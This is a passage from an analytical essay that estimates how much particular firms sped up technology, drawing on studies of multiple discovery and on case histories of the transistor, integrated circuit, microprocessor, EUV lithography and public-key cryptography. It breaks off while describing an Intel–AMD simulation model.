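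Kim and colleagues instead looked for pairs of physics papers from the same year that later researchers had used in similar ways, and checked 80 highly cited ones by hand. Of these papers, 34 reported independent simultaneous discoveries, 30 came from authors who had spread one discovery over several papers, and 16 were false alarms. These figures show how far an unchecked automatic count can overstate independent discovery. They don't measure how often it happens, because the method had already picked out likely simultaneous discoveries.

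### Counting multiples among all discoveries

Measuring how often multiple discovery occurs requires counting all the discoveries in some group, including those that only one team made. Clancy reviews several attempts to do this.

The oldest is a survey by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, who questioned 1,947 academic mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in the spring of 1966. About 1.2 percent said someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. Clancy assumes respondents were halfway through their projects on average, which puts the chance of being scooped at about 2.5 percent per project.

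The figure of 2.5 percent per project may be a little low. In the same survey, 63 percent of respondents said that someone had scooped them at least once in their careers. At 2.5 percent per project, a scientist would need about 40 projects to have a 63 percent chance of being scooped, which seems like a lot for an average career. Some respondents had probably dropped the scooped project before the survey, so they wouldn't have mentioned it when asked about their current work.

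The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had much better data. Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, normally submit each finished model to the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until publication. Hill and Stein didn't have to rely on anyone's memory to see when two teams had been working on the same or closely related proteins. For 1999 to 2017, they found multiple discovery for 2.9 percent of proteins. This is probably the most reliable of the counts, because the data bank is close to a complete record of the field's output. It covers only one kind of discovery, though. Biologists can list the proteins whose structures they don't yet know, whereas in many other fields finding the right question is a large part of the work.

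Painter and colleagues studied evolutionary medicine from 2007 to 2011 by tracking technical words that were new to the field, most of which came from other disciplines. Of 3,488 new words that stayed in use, 197 (5.6 percent) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers had the same authors, so Clancy thinks the true figure could be about 2 or 3 percent.

The management scholar Michaël Bikard looked for pairs of biomedical papers that other authors regularly cite together in the same parenthesis, which suggests that those authors credit both papers with the same finding. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, he describes the 10,927 pairs he found as a research tool for studying why one paper in a pair succeeds and the other doesn't. They are much less useful for estimating how often multiple discovery happens. Dividing them by the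 29.3 million papers in the database gives less than 0.04 percent, but nobody knows how many of those papers the method could have detected as part of a pair. It can detect a pair only if both papers have at least five citations and the full text of at least three papers citing both is available.

Patents give the lowest figure. Until 2013, the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied first. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office opened a proceeding called an interference to decide who had invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period and gets a frequency of about 0.02 percent.

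This surely underestimates how often people have the same idea. An interference required two applicants who both thought a patent worth pursuing, and an inventor who learned of a rival's claim could give up. Bikard argues that simultaneous discoveries are harder to see in patents than in scientific papers, because two scientific teams can share the credit for a discovery, while the patent system rewards only one.

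Clancy also estimates how often later inventors repeat an existing patent. Cotropia and Schwartz examined 1.4 million US patents issued between 1999 and 2007. Examiners cited about 14 percent of them when objecting that an application filed between 2008 and 2017 wasn't new. Applicants could often narrow their claims and still get a patent. Using data on how many applications fail altogether, Clancy estimates that at most 57 percent of these objections led to the application's failure. This implies that about 8 percent of the patents were truly reinvented over a decade, or 0.8 percent a year.

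Clancy calls this an upper bound but doesn't put much weight on it, and it could be wrong in either direction. It counts people who copied a patented idea and tried to disguise it, but misses people who searched the records, found the earlier patent and stopped work. A change in publication rules gives some evidence on how many rejected applicants didn't know about the earlier invention. When the patent office began to publish applications after 18 months, instead of when it granted the patent, the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by only 5 to 15 percent.

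### From a frequency to a waiting time

Clancy takes the figure of 2 to 3 percent and assumes that a project lasts one year. If the chance of rediscovery then stays at 2 to 3 percent a year, 54 to 67 percent of discoveries would still be missing 20 years later had their original discoverers not made them. If a project takes two years, the same figure implies a lower annual chance, and 74 to 82 percent would still be missing.

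The table applies the same calculation to other rediscovery rates. The first row uses Clancy's estimate for patents, and the last two rows illustrate what might happen with more popular problems.

| Chance of rediscovery per year | Still missing after 5 years | Still missing after 20 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 96% | 85% | 86 years |
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 34 years |
| 3% | 86% | 54% | 23 years |
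| 10% | 59% | 12% | 7 years |
| 25% | 24% | 0.3% | 2.4 years |

These waits are much longer than those in the previous section. In the example of five equal firms, the four rivals had a combined rate of 0.8 a year, or a 55 percent chance of rediscovery within a year. None of the studies finds anything close to this for a typical discovery. If the typical figures applied to a firm's main advances, most of those advances would have come decades later without the firm.

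The result depends heavily on how long a second team has to finish before it learns of the first. Clancy regards one year as too short for most research, but it could be too long for some kinds of data. Suppose a rival team appears in the protein data only if it finishes within six months of the first. Then 2.9 percent is a half-yearly figure, and 31 percent of the structures would still be missing after 20 years, compared with 56 percent if the period is a full year.

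The chance of rediscovery may also rise over time as people learn more about an area and a missing result becomes easier to find, or fall if researchers move on to other subjects and never return. Clancy mentions both possibilities, and we can't tell from the available data which is more common.

### Major inventions

Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, reports a far higher frequency. Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, took about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and looked for three kinds of parallel work on each. From weakest to strongest, these were an earlier description of a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, such as a 1926 patent for a kind of transistor; a serious attempt to build the invention; and a success or near-success. Potter found at least one kind of parallel work for 105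 of the inventions (55 percent) and parallel successes or near-successes for 72 (38 percent).

The 72 matter most for estimating a time shift. Someone who describes an idea may be decades away from making it work, and failed attempts can be evidence that a problem was hard. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831. Many people evidently wanted such a machine, but that was not enough to produce one quickly.

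Potter tried to exclude inventors who had copied others. Thomas Hancock, for example, apparently began work on vulcanized rubber only after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's. The historical record often doesn't show whether two efforts were independent, and Potter generally accepted historians' claims that they were, so the 38 percent may be somewhat too high. It could also be too low, because the timeline goes back two centuries and historians may have lost track of unsuccessful rivals.

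Converting 38 percent into a yearly rate again requires a time period, which Potter doesn't give. The rediscovery rate would be about 15 percent a year if these parallel inventors typically arrived within three years of one another, 9 percent if within five, and 5 percent if within ten. Some of Potter's cases were only one or two years apart. Two efforts produced an electron microscope in 1931 and 1932, and two very different steam turbines appeared in 1882 and 1884. A rate of around 10 percent a year for major inventions is therefore plausible, but the count alone doesn't establish it.

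### Why important ideas have more discoverers

Clancy and Potter agree that the difference between typical discoveries and major inventions most likely arises because people can often see in advance that an idea would be valuable, so more of them look for it. In an extreme case, more than 150 teams were working on a Covid-19 vaccine by 2020, according to INSEAD Knowledge.

The protein data provide the cleanest test. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations a paper on each protein would receive, using only facts known before anyone began work on its structure, such as whether the protein occurs in humans. Proteins with higher predicted citations attracted more teams. The most popular group of related proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Predicted citations are better evidence than actual citations, because two teams publishing the same result might draw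 attention to it and make it look more important than it was.

Other data support this, though less clearly. Hagstrom found that highly cited scientists were more likely to have been scooped, even after adjusting for how many papers they had written. In the patent data, later applicants were more likely to repeat patents that were valuable by other measures, such as whether the owner kept paying renewal fees.

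A made-up example shows that most discoveries can be fragile even when multiples are common among famous ones. Suppose that 95 percent of ideas have a 1 percent chance of rediscovery per year, and the other 5 percent, which everyone recognizes as important, have a 30 percent chance. The average is about 2.5 percent, in line with the surveys. But the important ideas account for about 60 percent of the multiples that occur within a year, so they would make up most of any list of cases. After 20 years without their original discoverers, almost all the important ideas would have been rediscovered, while 82 percent of the others would still be missing.

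Some of the gap between 3 and 38 percent comes from how the researchers counted, so importance probably isn't the whole explanation. Potter's categories are broader, since "the incandescent lamp" could have been invented in many ways, while a protein has one structure to find. Historians also look harder for the forgotten rivals of a famous inventor than for those of an obscure one. Nobody has measured how much of the gap these differences explain.

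### Ideas valued in advance and ideas valued in hindsight

If expected importance draws searchers, the ideas most at risk are those whose importance becomes clear only later. They may have as few searchers as an ordinary idea, even though losing them would matter far more. Clancy thinks progress is most fragile for these ideas. Lemley's account fits this, because inventions that really had a single inventor often came from an accident or an experimental error, and an accident can lead to something nobody was looking for.

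Potter doubts that the risk is large, because multiples are common overall in a timeline that includes both kinds of invention. The value of some, such as the miner's safety lamp, was obvious at the time, while people appreciated others, such as electrical induction, only later. This is a reasonable point but a weak test, as Potter recognizes. A stronger test would require separating the two kinds and comparing them, and it is often hard to tell what people expected at the time. A large share of the inventions that people valued only in hindsight could be among the 85 of the 190 without a known parallel. The timeline also can't include anything that was never invented because the one person who might have invented it worked on something else.

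The estimator should therefore ask how many people thought an advance was worth pursuing before the firm made it. The number pursuing it afterward can be very misleading, because the firm's success may have convinced them. If five companies copy a product within a year of its release, this shows that they were able to build it, but not whether they would have tried without the example.

### Communities that lost contact

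Wars and political divisions have sometimes kept two groups of researchers from learning about each other's discoveries for years. One group's discovery then doesn't stop the other from making it too, so rediscovery has more time to happen.

During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. The economists Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85 percent. They also found that before the war, the titles of American papers were about as similar to the titles of papers from Germany and its allies as they were to those of other American papers. The similarity between the two sides' titles then fell each year until the war ended, and it didn't fully recover afterward.

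This suggests that scientists keep working on the same things partly because they read each other's work. It is weaker evidence about rediscovery, because titles show what people were studying, not whether they would have reached the same results. If a German chemist changed subject in 1915, a colleague may have made the discovery the chemist would have made, or it may have come later.

The Cold War separation lasted much longer. Borjas and Doran describe how Andrey Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold built up areas of mathematics in Moscow in which Americans did far less work than the size of their profession would suggest. After the Soviet Union opened up, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that 20 years of effort had not solved. He had already asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Soviet researchers had done a lot of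 work on such problems. American mathematicians also began to cite Soviet papers much more often.

So a large and talented community can miss valuable results for decades. Yet the arrival of Soviet ideas didn't clearly transform American mathematics as a whole, since total output and citations changed little. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have crossed the border anyway, or that Americans may have found them independently. These explanations have very different implications for rediscovery. To tell them apart, Clancy proposes taking the 100 most cited Soviet papers that had stayed unknown abroad and checking how many had an American equivalent.

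The Soviet case at least shows that a field can lack many specific results without being far behind overall. American mathematicians had used the time they didn't spend on Kolmogorov's subjects to make other discoveries. If the milestone for a firm's time shift is the state of the whole field, losing a group of researchers may delay it by much less time than others would need to prove the same theorems.

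### From one invention to a whole firm

A rediscovery rate applies to one discovery, but a firm usually contributes many, and their total effect depends on how many of them the technology needs. At a rediscovery rate of 10 percent a year, the average wait for one missing advance is 9.5 years. If a technology needs three such advances and other people search for them separately, the average wait for the last of them is 17.4 years. If any one of the three would be enough, the average wait for the first is 3.2 years. An estimator can't determine which case applies from studies of individual discoveries.

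The observed rates also need the race model's corrections for replacement and spillovers. Some evidence on spillovers between rival inventors comes from *The determinants of parallel invention* (Kang and Bekkers, 2022), which studied patents from engineers developing mobile phone standards. Records showed which companies had received the same technical documents and which inventors had attended the same meetings. Both were associated with a higher likelihood of similar inventions by different companies, and attending the same meetings raised that likelihood up to about fivefold.

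Some of that increase may arise because engineers go to meetings about problems they are already working on. But if even part of it comes from the exchange of ideas, twin inventions are less independent than they look. Without the first company's engineers at the meeting, the second company might not have had its version of the idea so soon, or at all. A close rival is therefore weaker evidence that the first company was replaceable when the two had been in regular contact.

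Discovery is also only the first stage. Merton notes that scientists have often published a result that nobody noticed until someone else found it again. Inventions need even more work before they have any effect. Potter writes that many people had made light bulbs before Thomas Edison, but the bulbs were impractical. A second inventor with a working prototype may lack the money, factory or customers to turn it into a product, but counts of multiples give both inventors equal weight. These counts could greatly overstate the replaceability of a company whose main contribution is building things at scale.

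Merton's view of scientific genius also applies to firms. Great scientists have made many discoveries that others also made independently, so each one could have come from someone else. But it would have taken many people to make them all, and Merton concluded that a genius is equivalent to a considerable number of lesser scientists. Similarly, ten other labs might each have been about to make one of a firm's ten advances. The field would still be slower without the firm if making those advances left the labs less time for other work.

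Finally, a firm can delay improvements to its own invention. According to Lemley, the Wright brothers' first airplane didn't work very well, and Glenn Curtiss and others soon built better ones, but the Wrights' patent lawsuits delayed those planes by more than a decade. Without the Wrights, the first powered flight would probably have come later, but good airplanes might have come sooner.

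## Reconstructing who would have come next in chips and computing

For a famous advance, an estimator can often do better than apply an average rediscovery rate, because historians know who else was working on the problem and how far they had got. The procedure has five steps:

1. Name the advance precisely, and treat the idea, the first working version and practical production as separate milestones.
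2. List the others who were working on it.
3. Date the nearest rival's working version.
4. Check whether that rival depended on the firm, for example through its publications, its former staff or the news that it had succeeded.
5. Ask what else the field was waiting for, such as a purer material or a large customer.

The gap between the firm and its nearest rival understates the time shift if the rival relied on the firm's work, and overstates it if the rival slowed down after losing. The estimate is usually a range, and how hard a firm is to replace can differ between milestones.

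### The transistor

A transistor amplifies or switches an electrical signal. Vacuum tubes did this previously. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built the first working transistor in December 1947 at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. It had two closely spaced metal points pressed into a piece of germanium.

When Bell Labs came to patent its device in 1948, the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had already patented a similar one in 1926, so Bell's time shift for the idea is zero. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* notes that Lilienfeld almost certainly couldn't have built his device with the materials then available.

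Bell's closest rivals in building a working transistor were Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, two German physicists who worked near Paris for a subsidiary of Westinghouse. *How Europe Missed The Transistor* (Riordan 2005) recounts that Mataré noticed in early 1948 that one metal point on a piece of germanium could sometimes amplify the signal at another. Welker then made purer germanium, and in June 1948 they got consistent amplification, six months after Bell.

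They could not have copied Bell, which kept its device secret until June 30. The evidence for the June date is weaker, because it rests partly on Mataré's memory more than fifty years later. The company didn't apply for a patent until August 13, by which time the inventors had read Bell's explanation. A Bell researcher who visited in May 1949 saw a working device but thought it would be hard to establish whether the French had developed it independently. Riordan accepts that they did, and the project's history supports this, since Mataré had first seen the effect while working on German radar during the war.

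Both teams had been waiting for purer germanium, which wartime radar research on both sides had produced. In March 1945 Welker tested a different design, meant to control the current with an electric field, and found almost no effect. The Bell group tried nearly the same design that spring and got the same result. This is good evidence that materials and shared knowledge determined the timing, and that a time shift of about six months for the first working transistor is realistic.

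Bell would have been harder to replace in production. The French minister who funded Mataré and Welker didn't come when they invited him to a demonstration before Bell's announcement, but they had little trouble getting him to visit afterward. The French government was more interested in nuclear physics, and its support for the project faded within a few years. Bell also understood the physics better, which led to William Shockley's junction transistor. This was much easier to mass-produce, and by the mid-1950s nobody was trying to make the earlier kind.

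Mataré was still a capable competitor. He had worked out much of the correct explanation before hearing Bell's, and in 1953 his new company in Düsseldorf showed what was probably the first transistor radio. But by then he had been able to learn from Bell's results for five years. It seems a reasonable guess that mass production would have come one to four years later without Bell. This can only be a guess, because no rival tried to reach mass production without Bell's help.

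### The integrated circuit

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines several electronic components and their connections on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor usually share credit for inventing it, but their companies had very different effects on its development.

*Who Invented the IC?* (Laws, 2014) describes about a dozen earlier attempts. In 1949 an engineer at Siemens applied for a patent on a five-transistor amplifier on a single chip. In 1955 a team at Bell Labs built a counter on one piece of silicon that replaced eight transistors and dozens of other parts. But each of these devices could do only a specialized job, because its components shared the same active area without electrical isolation. Kilby's idea was to make every component a distinct element, so that designers could connect them into any circuit.

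Kilby demonstrated a prototype on September 12, 1958. Noyce wrote down a similar general scheme on January 23, 1959, about six weeks before Texas Instruments announced Kilby's work. Without Texas Instruments, then, the idea would have come about four months later. *Invention of the planar IC*, from the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, counts from Kilby's first conception in July, which makes the delay almost half a year.

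The first working version is harder to date. Fairchild had one in May 1960, 20 months after Kilby. An engineer at Westinghouse made chips similar to Kilby's in 1959, by cutting grooves to separate the components and joining them with wires, so the delay might have been only several months. But Texas Instruments probably sped up Fairchild's work, so the delay could also have been longer than 20 months. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Silicon Dioxide Solution*, Noyce called a meeting about the subject only after news of Kilby's circuit arrived. Nobody had witnessed the January notebook entry, which suggests that Noyce hadn't thought it very important. A range of several months to two years covers these possibilities.

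Texas Instruments made almost no difference to practical production. Workers had to attach the wires in Kilby's circuits by hand, and the company shipped only a few dozen to customers. Fairchild began selling chips in March 1961. Texas Instruments followed more than six months later and succeeded only after licensing Fairchild's manufacturing method.

That method, the planar process, is the strongest reason to think Fairchild mattered. In the best silicon transistors of the time, the sensitive junctions between layers were exposed at the edges, where a speck of dust could ruin them. Jean Hoerni, one of Fairchild's founders, proposed in December 1957 to leave a layer of silicon dioxide over the junctions instead of etching it away. The layer also insulated the surface, so Noyce could connect components by laying strips of metal on top, which in effect let Fairchild print whole circuits.

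It is hard to name anyone else who was about to do the same. According to a history published by the Electrochemical Society (2007), the planar process originated entirely at Fairchild. Bell Labs was the most likely alternative, since its researchers had reported by spring 1958 that the oxide layer protected the silicon beneath it. But engineers there thought the layer was full of impurities after manufacture and had to be removed. Bell also passed over the microchip. *How Bell Labs Missed the Microchip* (Riordan, 2006) blames this on Jack Morton, an executive so intimidating that colleagues did not challenge his mistakes.

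There are also reasons to expect a short delay. Every company selling the older transistors faced the dust problem, and missile builders badly wanted reliable parts. Fairchild waited more than a year to try Hoerni's idea. Moore, quoted in The Chip Letter's *The Invention of the Integrated Circuit*, blamed the company's photolithography, the optical method for putting patterns on silicon. Its camera could handle three patterns, and the new design needed four. As equipment improved, others would have found the experiment easier. Noyce, who knew the rivals well, said in 1975 that without Fairchild the integrated circuit would have arisen elsewhere "in the very near future." But he took for granted that the technology to make one already existed, and much of that technology was the planar process.

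I would estimate that practical chips would have arrived one to five years later without Fairchild, the same range a cautious reader would give. A delay near the middle of that range could have had further effects, because chipmakers also needed a customer. In 1962 MIT chose a Fairchild chip for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, against the advice of people who doubted its reliability. The Computer History Museum (2017) calls this the first production commitment to integrated circuits. Apollo used 200,000 of them through 1965, at $20 to $30 each, or $4 million to $6 million in total. If practical chips had arrived in 1964, MIT would have had to design the computer without them, and chipmakers would have lost their largest early buyer.

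### The microprocessor

A microprocessor puts a computer's central processing unit, the part that carries out a program's instructions, on a single chip. Intel had one, the 4004, working at the start of 1971, and Texas Instruments had a prototype, the TMX 1795, a month or two later. *The Surprising Story of the First Microprocessors* (Shirriff, 2016) reports that the lead designer of the Texas Instruments chip and a member of Intel's team agree on this gap. The gap alone does not show that Intel sped up the microprocessor by about six weeks.

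But Texas Instruments did not arrive at the single-chip processor independently. In early 1970 a Texas company, Computer Terminal Corporation, arranged for Intel to replace the processor board in its Datapoint 2200 terminal with one chip. Texas Instruments heard about the project, asked to compete and proposed a three-chip design. It started on a single chip only after Computer Terminal Corporation asked whether it could manage with one, as Intel was doing.

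Accounts differ on how much more Texas Instruments learned from Intel. Gary Boone, who led the work at Texas Instruments, said the team received hints but no proprietary information. Intel engineers said their detailed design documents had reached Texas Instruments through the customer. Laws (2018) says in *Who Invented the Microprocessor?* that Texas Instruments saw an early copy of Intel's specification. The best physical evidence is that the chip reproduced an error from Intel's documentation, which left part of the chip broken (*The Texas Instruments TMX 1795*, 2015). The gap of a month or two is therefore not a usable estimate.

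Without Intel's example, Texas Instruments might have built the three-chip version and waited until one chip could hold three times as many transistors. If transistor counts doubled every one to two years, the wait would have been 1.6 to 3.2 years. This estimate is probably too high, since Texas Instruments had a single chip working within about a year of being asked for one.

Other engineers were also reducing the number of chips in a processor. Autonetics built one from 24 chips in 1967, and Four-Phase Systems used nine in 1970. By mid-1971, at least three groups had put a whole calculator on one chip. Those calculators couldn't run other programs, but they showed that a single chip could hold a useful amount of logic. I estimate the delay to an independent single-chip processor at one to two years.

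The idea of the microprocessor did not depend on Intel. Westinghouse engineers discussed something close to it in print in 1964. Intel's patent attorney advised that a computer on a chip was too obvious to be worth patenting, and Datapoint's attorney gave similar advice. Laws and Shirriff both conclude that the microprocessor was inevitable. They are probably right, but an inevitable technology can still arrive several years earlier or later.

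The companies weren't working as fast as they could, either. Intel put both of its microprocessor projects on hold for months. IEEE Spectrum describes the 4004 as an understaffed side project to bring in cash while Intel developed memory chips. Texas Instruments had 45,000 employees when Intel had about 100, so size was a poor guide to which company would finish first.

Intel seems to have mattered more for turning the microprocessor into a product. Computer Terminal Corporation tested the Texas Instruments chip and rejected it. Texas Instruments offered the chip to other companies, including Ford, which considered it as an engine controller. Texas Instruments then gave up on the chip to concentrate on calculators. Intel's customers also lost interest, but Intel took back the rights to its chips and sold the chips to any buyer.

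Boone later wrote that Intel's work from 1972 to 1975 "made possible this industry, or at least hurried it along." As an engineer from a rival company, he had little reason to flatter Intel, though his letter seems to have been part of a legal discussion about credit. "Hurried it along" fits the evidence better, because the falling cost of transistors would eventually have attracted other companies to the business. Intel plausibly sped up the industry by one to three years. The upper end of that range reflects the fact that a much larger company had a working chip and dropped it.

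### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Chipmakers use lithography machines to project circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a very short wavelength, so it can draw very fine patterns, but air and glass absorb it. EUV machines therefore work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. They make the light by firing lasers at 50,000 drops of tin per second. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of these machines.

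The idea for extreme ultraviolet lithography came from outside ASML. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) traces it to Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT, who presented early results to a skeptical audience in 1986. Researchers at AT&T proposed a similar approach to the US government that year and got an extremely negative review. By the late 1990s, the United States, Japan and Europe all had research programs.

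ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006. Its nearest rival, Nikon, said in 2007 that its first two machines would go to customers. In March 2009, *Nikon EUVL development progress update* (Miura, Murakami and colleagues, 2009) reported that Nikon had a fully integrated machine that could expose a whole wafer. Nikon was thus one to three years behind at the prototype stage.

Sources disagree about when Nikon gave up. Tom's Hardware gives 2008, while VerWey gives 2011. The later date is more convincing because Nikon published the wafer results in 2009, and Nikon's *LithoVision Presentations Highlight EUV HVM Challenges* describes continuing work toward production machines in 2011. Canon had quit by 2009, so Nikon was ASML's last competitor. Nikon quit after building a working prototype, when turning it into a product had become too expensive. ASML needed money too, and in 2012 Intel, Samsung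 and TSMC together committed $6 billion to fund its research and buy its shares. The first consumer products with EUV-made chips appeared only in 2019.

Everyone else failed to produce EUV machines, but ASML's success may have driven out rivals who would otherwise have continued, as a small head start can in a patent race. Their failure therefore doesn't prove that the world would have no EUV machines without ASML.

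A good deal of evidence supports the objection. The US government prevented the American research consortium, EUV LLC, from licensing its technology to Japanese toolmakers, but let ASML join in 1999. The consortium's former head later wrote that this prevented strong competition from developing. In 2001 ASML bought SVG Lithography, the last American toolmaker, which also gave it an advantage in winning orders from Intel. Without ASML, the consortium would have had to work with SVG or persuade the government to admit Nikon.

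But some of Nikon's and Canon's problems had nothing to do with ASML. Canon had invested heavily in X-rays, and Nikon kept developing an electron-beam method until 2005. Intel bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds in 2003, partly to get Nikon to commit to EUV. The customers' $6 billion can't explain Nikon's withdrawal, because the money came a year after Nikon withdrew. The price of a machine also rose from at most $20 million in 2001 to $120 million in 2010, which would have frightened any manufacturer.

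I think the objection is partly right. The market could support at least one supplier, and if ASML had never existed, Nikon would have had much more reason to stay. If Nikon had kept to its lag of one to three years, EUV products would have appeared between 2020 and 2022. Nikon also had technical troubles, so a delay of one to five years seems likely.

The answer would be different if ASML had closed in 2012, after its rivals had left. ASML took 13 years to get from a prototype to products, so a company starting in 2012 with an old prototype and working at the same speed would have finished in 2025, six years late. A company starting from where ASML stood in 2001, when it assigned a small group to build a prototype, would have needed 18 years and finished 11 years late. These figures are pessimistic, since ASML's suppliers and engineers would still have been available. ASML's three big customers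 might well have bought the company and kept the team together, in which case the delay could have been a year or less.

If the machine had come late, chips would not have been delayed by as much. In the mid-1990s the industry expected to need a new kind of lithography by 2005, but chips kept improving for years after that without one because engineers found ways to get finer patterns from the older machines. ASML estimates that a chip of the 7-nanometer generation takes 9 lithography steps with EUV and 34 without it. The extra steps are slow and expensive, but they produce working chips. Canon has spent more than a decade developing a way to stamp patterns directly onto silicon. According to Fortune (2024), Canon said the method was commercially viable and could match the most advanced chips in a few years. If ASML had never existed, more money would probably have gone into such alternatives.

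Early in the development of EUV, Intel may have been harder to replace than ASML. When the US Department of Energy stopped funding EUV research in the 1990s, Intel paid to keep the researchers together. It then led the consortium that committed $250 million to the national laboratories. The decision was close. In SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*, a participant recalls that Intel's chief executive, Andy Grove, pounded the table in anger at the proposal and agreed only because Moore saw no alternative. Japan and Europe had their own programs, so EUV research would have continued without Intel, but the American effort was the best funded.

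### Public-key cryptography

In the other cases, the runner-up usually heard about the winner within months. Public-key cryptography is unusual because one group kept its work secret for more than twenty years. The method lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key, and it protects most traffic on the internet.

James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed in January 1970 that such a system was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it in November 1973. GCHQ published nothing about this until 1997. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea in November 1976, and in April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found essentially the same method as Cocks.

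The second discovery of the idea came almost seven years after the first, and the second discovery of a practical method about three and a half years after the first. These gaps are much shorter than the decades implied by average rediscovery rates, but long compared with those between rival chipmakers.

The MIT team was independent of GCHQ but not of Stanford, since its members began work after reading Diffie and Hellman's paper. They found a practical method in five months. At GCHQ, where few people could know of the problem, the same step took almost four years. This gap is what one would expect if publication brings more people to a problem, though one comparison can't prove that openness caused it.

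GCHQ had no effect on public cryptography while it kept its work secret, so it could not have replaced Diffie and Hellman at Stanford. If they had done something else, the public would have had to wait for another researcher who published openly. That would most likely have been Ralph Merkle, who thought of a related scheme as a student at Berkeley in 1974 and published it in 1978. The time shift for the public idea is therefore probably less than two years. An estimator who counted GCHQ as the nearest rival would have put the shift at zero, because GCHQ had the idea first.

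### When a firm is hard to replace

The table gives the estimated delay from removing each chip company. The figures for practical production are the least certain.

| Firm removed | Idea | First working version | Practical production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell Labs (transistor) | None | About 6 months | 1 to 4 years |
| Texas Instruments (integrated circuit) | 4 to 6 months | Several months to 2 years | Almost none |
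| Fairchild (integrated circuit) | None | None | 1 to 5 years |
| Intel (microprocessor) | None | 1 to 2 years | 1 to 3 years |
| ASML, never founded (EUV) | None | 1 to 3 years | 1 to 5 years |
| ASML, closed in 2012 (EUV) | None | None | Under 1 year to 11 years |

In most rows the delay grows from left to right, because rivals with an idea or a prototype often lacked the money, customers or patience to manufacture it. Texas Instruments is the exception, because the industry went on to make a different circuit from Kilby's.

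The size of the time shift depends on how many others were following the same approach, rather than on how many rivals the firm had. This agrees with the race model's result that a firm with an unusual approach is harder to replace. In the lithography case, few rivals did go with a larger shift. But only two teams are known to have been close to a working transistor in 1948, and they finished six months apart. Fairchild had several competitors in silicon transistors, including much larger companies, but none of them seems to have been trying the planar process.

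High capital cost better predicts what happens after a firm leaves. In 2012, almost nobody except ASML's own customers could have raised the billions needed to replace it. Yet a firm can be hard to replace without spending much. Fairchild's founders built the camera for their first transistors from three lenses bought at a camera store. Their advantage came from trying something Bell's experts had ruled out.

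Tacit know-how, meaning skill that people learn by doing the work and can't easily write down, helps to explain why Texas Instruments needed more than six months to match Fairchild's chips. But know-how moves when people do. Shockley took Bell's silicon methods to California in 1955, and the eight employees who left him in 1957 took them to Fairchild. If a company closes but its staff stay together, the need for tacit know-how may hardly slow the field, whereas if they scatter, somebody has to learn it again.

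Five histories are too few to separate these influences, especially because EUV lithography combined few rivals, high costs and much tacit know-how. All five are also famous successes with well-documented runners-up, so they probably make firms look more replaceable than they usually are.

The delays in the table can't be added together either, because the companies were connected. Fairchild's founders learned their methods from a former Bell scientist, and two of them, Noyce and Moore, left in 1968 to start Intel. Without Bell Labs, the first transistor might have come only six months later, but Fairchild might not have existed to invent the planar process, or Intel to sell the microprocessor.

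## Estimating a firm's effect from market data and legal changes

Case histories like those of the transistor and the chip depend on a judgment about what the runner-up would have done. Economists have tried to replace some of that judgment with data on prices, sales and research spending. The natural approach would be to compare places that have the firm with places that don't.

For some products, economists can estimate a firm's effect by comparing separate markets. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of the methods in this section, gives the example of ready-mix concrete, which starts to set soon after mixing, so trucks can't carry it far. The industry therefore consists of hundreds of separate local markets. If a concrete company closes in one town, an economist can look at similar towns where no company closed. Intel and its main rival, AMD, by contrast,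 each sell the same microprocessors all over the world, so there is no country where an economist can see what chips would have been like without AMD. Comparing the years before and after a firm's arrival doesn't help much, because the rest of the technology was changing at the same time.

Simple comparisons between markets can mislead, even with data on hundreds of them. Firms enter markets where business is good, so towns with many rivals also tend to have better customers, which hides some of the harm rivals do to one another's profits. In two studies the survey describes, the estimated effect of a rival was much too close to zero until the researchers accounted for lasting differences between markets.

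Researchers can work around the missing comparison group in two ways. They can build a model of the industry, fit it to the data and run it again without the firm. Or they can find an outside event, such as a court order, that changed the firm's role in some technologies but not others. Researchers can use the simulation to estimate directly what would have happened without the firm, but they have to make many assumptions. Studying a legal change requires fewer assumptions but usually answers a narrower question.

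### A simulated world without AMD

The best-known simulation of this kind is in Goettler and Gordon's *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (2011). Intel and AMD sold about 95 percent of the processors in personal computers. Speed tests measure a processor's quality directly, so there was no need to count patents. The data cover the 48 quarters from 1993 to 2004 and include each firm's prices, production costs, sales, research spending and chip speeds, along with surveys of which processors households already owned.

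AMD's research budget was about one-fourth of Intel's, yet from 1999 its chips were often as good as Intel's and sometimes better. The speed of each firm's best chip rose by an average of 10 or 11 percent per quarter, but in more than a fifth of quarters it didn't rise at all.

In the model, each firm sells one processor and chooses a price and a research budget every quarter. Research either succeeds, which makes the firm's next chip 20 percent faster, or fails, which leaves it unchanged. If the firm spends x million dollars, then:

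Probability of success = ax/(1 + ax)

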